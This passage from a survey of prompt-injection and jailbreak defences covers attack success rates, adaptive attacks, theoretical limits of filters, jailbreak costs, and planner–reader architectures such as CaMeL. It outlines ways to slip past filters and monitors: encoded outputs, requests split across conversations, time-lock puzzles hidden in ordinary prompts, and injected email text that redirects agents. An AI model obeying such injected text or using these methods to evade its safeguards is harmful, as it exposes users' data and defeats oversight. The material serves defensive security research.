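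Attacks on stacked defences bear this out: Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several guardrails.

Anthropic's published figures for its browser extension show how much the protection added by a layer can vary. An automated attacker tried many known injection techniques against four models, first with no added safeguards, then with an older set, then with an improved set.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
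|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Dividing each figure by the one for the model alone gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguards let through. The old safeguards let through about 78% for the two Sonnet models, 93% for Haiku and 95% for Opus, so they added the least protection where the model was already strongest. This would make sense if the attacks that beat a robust model are also harder to filter, but four models are too few to establish that. The improved safeguards let through between 14% and 20%.

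### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. Three independent filters that together miss 0.1% of attacks would hold out for about 1,000 attempts on average. With the shared blind spot, an attacker who kept trying different attacks would need about 20. A program can make either number quickly unless something stops it, which is one reason to monitor accounts across conversations.

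Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The security company Gray Swan holds public contests in which thousands of expert red-teamers attack leading models. It built a benchmark for tool-using agents from contest attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

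| Attempts | Reported | Independent attempts | If 37% of cases never yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column assumes that the attacker can never succeed in 37% of test cases and has an independent 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest. This fits the reported figures almost perfectly, but so would other mixtures, and three data points are too few to tell which is right. For example, the attacker might have a very small chance per attempt in the 37% of cases, and the overall success rate would then keep rising after the hundredth attempt.

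In either version, the average covers both easy and hard targets. An attacker who wants one particular victim's data may fail a hundred times, but one who sends a single message to each of a hundred randomly chosen targets has a 4.7% chance with each, so the formula for independent attempts applies and at least one success is nearly certain. Mass attacks on mail assistants would be more like the second case.

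The benchmark reuses attacks from the contests. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attempts, to test injections against coding agents without extra safeguards. Against Opus 4.5 in its standard mode, Shade succeeded in 0.7% of cases with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 75%. When the model reasoned at length before acting, the success rates were 0.3% and 10.0%. Against the older Sonnet 4.5 in standard mode, they were 29.9% and 87.5%.

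Anthropic ran Shade with and without its deployed safeguards on agents that operate a computer through its screen. For Opus 4.5 in standard mode, the safeguards halved the attack success rate after 200 attempts, from 28.6% to 14.3%. For Sonnet 4.5, they cut the single-attempt rate from 28.4% to 18.9%, but the rate after 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is probably noise, because all the 200-attempt figures are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 test cases, and one extra case would account for it. Still, safeguards that stop a third of successful single attempts may do little against an attacker who keeps trying.

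Newer models generally resist attacks better, though some results are worse. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in the coding test. On computer use, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. No attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on computer use when it reasoned at length. Anthropic responded to that result by promising stronger attacks, so Opus 4.6 may have faced a harder test.

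Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows a larger improvement in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful browser attacks in 129 scenarios, and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The computer-use scores are also a reason for caution, because an attack success rate of zero there did not hold for the next model tested.

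### Testing against attackers who adapt

When Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This result is the main reason to distrust low attack success rates from fixed test sets. Each of their automated methods repeatedly generates attacks, scores the results and uses the best attempts to produce the next ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

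Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents, succeeded 2% of the time with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% with adaptive search. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time. MELON runs the agent a second time and relies partly on the attacker not knowing how that run works. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker lacked that knowledge and 95% when the attacker had it.

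Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence can score well on a fixed test set by fitting attacks its designers could already see. Defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Automated attacks aren't a sufficient replacement for fixed tests, because on a subset of the scenarios the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A failed attempt to break a defence is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

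Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Those attacking detectors also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider rarely would. The 90% figures are therefore not estimates of how often criminals succeed. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

But attackers do not always need large resources to succeed. Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker at most ten rounds of refinement and no access to any model's weights, though the attacker knew how the defence worked and could see its responses. The attacks still succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defence configurations for agents that rely only on screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the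 harmful action, such as entering login details on the attacker's page, before any alarm.

Attacks tuned on one agent also worked on others without further changes. This matters for prompt injection because an attacker can practise on their own copy of an assistant and send the victim only the finished attack. The victim's filters would then have only one attempt to detect, however many the attacker made beforehand.

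### Judging text by its meaning

Some limits on filters are mathematical. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes two arguments for such limits, one about programs and one about codes. Both apply to filters that judge what a text means rather than check it for listed words.

The first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation about what programs do, as distinct from how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Acting like malware is one such behavior. Since users can give models programs and ask for programs back, no filter can classify every exchange correctly.

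Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that rejects every program it can't verify. Such a filter may miss nothing, but it will reject many harmless programs.

The second argument works for texts of limited length. It makes these assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation g that the user describes, and so can deliver its answer in code.
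- If a text is forbidden, its coded form is forbidden too for anyone who can decode it.
- The filter does not know which codes the user can reverse.

Under these assumptions, the only consistent rules are to permit every output or to permit none. Suppose the rules permit a text *a* and forbid a text *b*, and let *g* be the code that swaps them. A user who knows *g* can turn *a* back into *b*, so the second assumption forbids *a* for that user. Any user might know *g*, so the filter has to block *a* for everyone. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

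The proof is valid, but its most extreme codes pose little threat. A user whose codebook pairs a weather report with a weapon recipe must already have the recipe. General ciphers are the practical danger because they can disguise a text the user has never seen. Their output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse, though this inconveniences some legitimate users.

Models also don't fully satisfy the first assumption, because disguising the output makes them less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found. Models with code-execution tools come closer, because the tool can do the encoding exactly. The result also concerns only filters that check the output alone. An exchange classifier checks the prompt as well, although the first argument applies again when the instructions are written as a program.

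Glukhov and colleagues describe another route that needs no code. A user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. Each answer is permissible on its own, so even a filter that judged every single conversation correctly would let it through. The user has to know how the parts fit together, so this route is more useful to skilled attackers than to novices.

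### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, which depends on the gap in computing power between a filter and its model. In their setup, the filter either passes each prompt on to the model or rejects it. During training, the filter can query the model and see its answers, but not its internals. It must accept nearly all prompts from a source of innocent ones, and that source must be highly varied.

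Their main theorem is that, for any such source, there exist a model and a way of producing harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

The standard puzzle starts with n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a random number r. The task is to compute

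r^(2^t) mod n

the remainder after squaring r repeatedly, t times, and dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, someone without the primes has to do the t squarings one after another. Someone who knows them can first replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, for example, ten squarings modulo 55 give 16. The shortcut reduces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 24, and 2²⁴ mod 55 is also 16. However large t becomes, the reduced exponent stays below 40.

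In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts using random bits and replaces those bits with the hidden data. Because the data looks random, the prompt looks like any other the program might have written. The model reconstructs the bits, performs the t squarings to solve the puzzle, and decrypts the request. A filter without time for the squarings can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

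The theorem shows that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues admit that their example is contrived. It contains a decoder built for this purpose, and nothing in the proof implies that Claude or GPT behaves this way. They argue that flaws which look artificial in theory have led to real losses, citing a 2016 exploit that took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts. This is a fair reason not to treat a prompt filter as a guarantee, but it provides little evidence of how often filters fail on existing models.

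The main theorem also does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter that strong would still run the untrusted model. It does not cover a probe of the model's activations either, because the probe reads the internals while the model does the decoding.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that screen answers, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof constructs a measure of harm that no efficient filter can evaluate from the text. This could matter for a complex business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee, but it matters less for explicit weapon instructions, which an expert can recognise.

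### Raising the attacker's cost

The usual reply is that imperfect layers are still useful because they make attacks take more effort. The best-known evidence comes from AISI. Its red team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the effort needed has grown for some systems. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

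The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours comes from comparing only two systems. The 10-minute attack was already public, while the red team had to invent the seven-hour one, so part of the increase reflects the lack of a ready-made method. Forcing an attacker to invent a method is still a gain, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI attributes the increase to added layers, including extra safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster fixes for discovered jailbreaks.

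Greater general ability doesn't seem to produce the same gain. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the red team, attributes the improvement to targeted investment, which would explain why it is so uneven. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

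Newer figures show continued progress among the best-defended systems and very weak protection elsewhere. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Six hours for a topic outside biology isn't directly comparable with the seven-hour figure, but it is far longer than 10 minutes. Attackers are also automating, and AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presents an automated technique that has produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

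FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much money it takes to jailbreak a model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, using a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

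| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI attributes the two strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker using this particular toolkit, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

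Having to spend $14,000 or seven hours would deter a curious teenager, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group. Only the first attacker has to spend that money or time. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse and share it, so the average money or time spent per use keeps falling until the developer fixes the weakness. Attackers can also avoid the expense by switching to a weaker model that can still provide the information they need.

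AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so that eventually some poorly protected model will have that ability. It therefore argues only that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to find, which gives others time to prepare.

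## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

A model that reads hostile text may well obey it, so some structural defences divide the work between two models to limit what obeying can achieve. One model decides which tools to call and never reads outside text, while the other reads outside text but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an email then has no direct route to the model that chooses the next action.

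### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) divided an assistant into three parts. The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any time. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

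The controller passes variable names to the privileged model instead of the text they hold. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller inserts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2. When the privileged model outputs an instruction to display VAR2, the controller shows the summary to the user.

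Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, because a category name from the list can't contain a new instruction.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the separation. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text copied from a hostile page. And an attacker who hijacks a summary can still use it to try to persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

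Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another flaw. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to read the notes, extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it makes exactly the tool calls it planned.

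### How CaMeL works

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to fix this flaw. It keeps the two models but replaces their step-by-step exchange with a program. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

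For the mail assistant, the user's request was to answer a supplier's message and propose a free time on Thursday. The program might look like this:

```
supplier = find_contact("supplier")
message  = get_latest_email(sender=supplier)
slot     = get_free_time(day="Thursday")
reply    = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Draft a reply to [message] that proposes [slot]")
send_email(recipient=supplier, subject="Thursday", body=reply)
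```

The interpreter attaches labels to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two kinds: sources, which record where a value came from, and readers, which record who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. In this example, the labels could be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| supplier | User's address book | User and supplier |
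| message | Supplier | User and supplier |
| slot | Calendar tool | Anyone, because the tool returns only a free time |
| reply | Supplier's message, calendar tool, quarantined model | User and supplier |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or refuses the call based on its arguments and their labels. A sensible policy for sending mail would require that the address come from the user or the address book, and that the recipient be permitted to read the body. Both conditions hold here, so the system sends the reply. If either condition fails, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

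Suppose the supplier's message contains the hostile passage about forwarding bank details. The privileged model wrote the program before the interpreter fetched the message, and it never reads the passage. The quarantined model does read it and may obey it, but it can only produce a string, which the interpreter stores in `reply`. Even if that string contains a well-formed command to search the mailbox, the interpreter treats it as text in the body of an email. The program has no line that searches for bank details, and its only outgoing message goes to the supplier.

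The labels matter when a tool call's arguments come from untrusted text. If the user had asked the assistant to send a contract to the address in the supplier's message, the program would contain a legitimate call whose recipient came from untrusted text. The policy would refuse the call or ask the user about the address, a check the Dual LLM pattern lacked in Bob's case.

### What the guarantee covers

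Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central guarantee as control-flow integrity. A system has this property if every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. In symbols,

P = plan(u, d)

c = run(P, x)

where u is the request, d the trusted descriptions, P the program, x all the outside text and c the resulting sequence of tool calls. The outside text x does not appear in the first equation, so an attacker who controls it cannot change the program. It does appear in the second, so the attacker may influence the arguments of a call, or which branch the program takes at an "if". Every call must still come from a line that the privileged model wrote in advance.

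The policy adds a second guarantee about data, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states mathematically: changing data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. The subject line "Thursday" passes such a test because it is a constant in the program, but the body of the reply does not.

Both guarantees hold even if the quarantined model follows an injected instruction, but they depend on the interpreter, labels and policies being correct and on the privileged model translating the request faithfully. Those parts make up the system's trusted base.

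### What remains outside it

An attacker can still make the quarantined model produce false content. The supplier's message could cause it to write that the user accepts a price increase, and the assistant would send this to the supplier under the user's name. No rule would block the reply, because the plan included one and the supplier was allowed to read it. An attacker could also make the model write a false summary for the user.

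False content can also make a program take the wrong branch. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They applied CaMeL's separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen, with plans that include routine steps such as dismissing a cookie notice. An advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open the attacker's site. The plan included the click, but a model misled by the advertisement supplied the target. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the page's code and consulting a second model as defenses, but found attacks that got past both.

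Private information can leak through a side channel even when a program never sends it. If a program opens a supplier's tracking page only when the mailbox contains an unpaid invoice, the supplier can infer from the visit that the invoice exists. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that a refusal can also leak information. In one of its examples, an attacker who sees a refused request with its arguments can learn about the private notes that influenced them, but one who sees only the name of the refused tool learns nothing.

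A policy can also be wrong for the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses a rule for sending mail that requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient. That rule is tolerable for a fixed meeting reminder, because an attacker who redirects the reminder gains little. But a document the user selected could also count as trusted, and an injection could then send it to anyone. In Willison's account of nearly the same program, the rule checks the recipient instead.

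The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison points out that even experts make mistakes, citing a phishing attack that fooled the security researcher Troy Hunt when he was jet-lagged.

A policy that checks one tool call at a time also can't express some reasonable requirements. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before its agent finishes. Their extension to CaMeL translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

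### Several agents working together

The guarantee for one agent does not necessarily hold for a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent, all three protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to also email the data to an outsider.

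The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans. But the coordinator pasted the contaminated summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request, including the untrusted text, as trusted instructions from its user. The model then wrote a program with an extra line that sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted text. Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. The attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately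 protected agents, and zero with the remedy.

The benchmark's attacks were too weak to measure the benefit for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show it is immune to better ones.

The method also depends on tools with narrow purposes. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's controls to agents that type commands into a computer's shell, and found almost no change in attack success. The finding applies only to that adaptation, but a weaker result for shell agents is unsurprising, because a plan that permits "run a command" allows far more actions than one that permits "read the calendar".

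### What the separation costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that CaMeL's designers reported. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% solved by an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

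CaMeL reduces task completion much more with weaker models. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 63.5% to 30.0% and used more than seven times as many tokens. The privileged model has to write a working program for data it has never seen, and a small model often fails at this.

CaMeL still reduces the performance of stronger models, though by less. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because CaMeL's planner, unlike an ordinary agent, cannot look at a result to work out its structure.

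Separating the models can also protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address from an email is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the user's request but not the contents of the mailbox.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the published evidence for this family of defences comes from static tests, which also gave many filters good reputations that they later lost. The comparison with filters is only partly fair, because rewording an injection cannot change a program that the planner wrote before reading it. The rest of the system still needs adaptive tests, because attackers could look for a badly written policy, a missing label or a branch they could exploit.

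### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

Many applications don't need an agent that can write programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs differ in how much the agent can still do.

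| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Any request the menu doesn't cover, and any reasoning about results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Changing course after reading something; text can still alter a call's details |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Free-form findings, and comparisons that need several documents at once |
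| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted results by name only | Planning based on what those results contain |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The same, with extra work to write and run the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that would have helped with the answer |

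In a very restrictive design, a shop's support bot might only be able to retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password page. Text in a product review could not affect the bot, because the model never reads the review. The bot does little more than a search box that can interpret ordinary sentences, but that may be enough for the shop.

Map-reduce suits jobs that repeat one simple judgement. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only yes or no, depending on whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. The hostile file can't affect how the system treats any other file.

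Plan-then-execute allows more varied work, but its protection depends on which tools are in the plan and whether an attacker can choose what they act on. An assistant asked to sort files might commit to using only a search command and a move command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could still make the assistant use those commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

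Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. For example, a car dealer's bot can turn a customer's message into a database query, then delete the message, including any plea for a huge discount, before writing a quote.

For a mail and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to have little downside, since the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. One of their example requests is harder to handle this way. The user asks the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants, based on recent emails. A fixed plan can search the mailbox and then reply, but the search terms have to come from the sender's message, and a hostile sender could ask for bank details. The sender can't change the order of the calls, but only a policy on who may read the search results prevents the leak.

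### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. In the mail example, the supplier asks about delivery dates, which the user's request does not mention. The plan therefore has no step for looking up the order, so the reply can propose a meeting but can't answer the question. An ordinary agent would read the question in the message and search for the order.

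Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require this kind of replanning. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require it, covering shopping, software projects and everyday errands. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one legitimate instruction that the agent must follow. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, which requires fetching a code from the user's email.

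Four system-level defences did badly. Tool Filter chooses the tools at the start and disables the rest. Progent, which belongs to the permission systems for ordinary agents, updates its rules as the task proceeds. DRIFT makes an initial plan but lets a second model approve departures from it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
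|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also scored zero on all three measures with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. An assistant that did nothing would get the same result, so the zero attack success rate is little evidence of its security here. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to CaMeL's fixed program.

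That explanation is probably right for many of the tasks, but it may not account for every failure. *ROPE* (2026) classed 22 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request, and CaMeL completed none of those either. Some of them may still have required the agent to follow an unexpected instruction, such as a login prompt. *AutoDojo* (2026) suggests another cause. It left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. The score of zero therefore applies to CaMeL as Li and colleagues ran it, and better preparation might raise the score on the more predictable tasks.

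Meta SecAlign, a trained model, best balanced completing tasks with resisting attacks in the AgentDyn tests. It completed 55.0% of tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and the same defence had largely failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search. CaMeL's separation would be far more attractive if it could handle tasks like AgentDyn's without letting the attacker's text back into the planner.

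Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with their own benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads. None of the eight defences they tested provided strong protection while keeping the agent useful and delays low. Some of those that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and others refused complex tasks early.

### Planning for every case in advance

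A planner can recover flexibility by writing a program with many more branches. Foerster and colleagues had to do this for their screen-operating agents, because a planner that can't see the screen has no information about whether a browser is open or a login box has appeared. Their planner writes a check for each likely situation and a response to each outcome. At run time, a quarantined model views the screen and returns yes or no for the checks, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

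The programs are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that a given run never used. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A variant in which the planner produced one step at a time, still without seeing the screen, used 29.6 times as many.

Isolated agents kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. An undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 automatically checked tasks. The isolated version solved 62 of those when it could try five different plans, and 31 (28%) with a single plan. The 57% figure assumes that something can identify the successful attempt and that failed attempts do no damage, so it is a better guide to what future planners might achieve than to how the system would perform today.

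Branches also help only with situations the planner can predict. The planner could write separate branches for supplier questions about delivery dates, prices and invoices, but it could not predict every question. Each additional branch gives an attacker another path to steer the system towards.

### Letting the planner read a little

In AgentSys, designed by Wen and colleagues, the main agent can replan using short extracts of tool output. Before each tool call, it declares what information it wants back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker model reads the tool's full output and returns those items in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Software rejects any answer that isn't valid JSON, and the system deletes the worker's context when it finishes.

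A worker can call further tools. Before any call that would change something, such as sending a message, another model checks whether the call fits the user's request. This validator sees the request and a record of earlier calls but not the raw tool outputs. If the validator rejects the call, a sanitiser removes passages that look like instructions and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

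For the supplier's email, the main agent could request "the sender's question" and receive a sentence about delivery dates. It could then search for the order and answer properly, which the CaMeL program could not do. Wen and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, as well as versions with parts removed.

| System | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
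| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys with only the separate workers | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys without the separate workers | 62.5% | 8.6% |

The separate workers provide most of the protection. They also keep the main agent's context short, which Wen and colleagues think is why it did slightly better than the undefended agent. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent and roughly half as many as CaMeL.

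However, AgentSys does not have control-flow integrity, because the main agent reads text that an attacker may have influenced. A field for the sender's question can hold a malicious sentence instead. The validator would not catch a tool call that the main agent made as a result, since it checks only the workers' calls. When Wen and colleagues tested this weakness, a handwritten attack aimed at the returned fields raised the attack success rate to 1.4%, and an automated attacker that revised its attempts raised it to 2.1%. The automated attacker succeeded 6.9% of the time in the banking tasks.

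Those rates are low, but a more capable search might find attacks that succeed more often. The utility figures also come from AgentDojo, where few tasks require replanning, so they are stronger evidence that AgentSys doesn't impair ordinary work than that it handles the tasks it was designed for.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that structure is useful even when a model or a person must make the final decision, because it can give them a small item and a limited choice instead of raw outside text. The benefit depends on how small the item is. If the main agent asked only for an order number and the software accepted only digits, the supplier's message could make the agent look up the wrong order but could not give it an instruction. AgentSys's check for valid JSON does not enforce such tight limits. A developer who added them would have to decide, for each tool, how little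 information the planner needs.

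## Checking every action against permissions and data labels

A planner that reads outside text may propose any action an attacker wants. The system can still prevent the harm if ordinary software checks each tool call and runs only those the rules allow. Half a century ago, security engineers worked out how such a check should behave. With agents, the harder problems are choosing the rules and knowing where each piece of data came from.

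### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no commercial system was fit for this, because a malicious user could write a program that seized control of the operating system. The report proposed building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do.

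The mechanism has to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time didn't meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own memory, but suspended the check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as this mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. The panel doubted that hiring attackers could replace verification, because if the attackers failed to break in, the owner still wouldn't know whether the system was secure.

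In an agent, the monitor sits between the model's tool call and the tool. A second language model makes a poor monitor, because nobody can verify it completely. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. The monitor must also receive actions in a form that rules can describe. Browser agents produce clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking a point on the screen would be useless. The ceLLMate system therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, which show what each click does.

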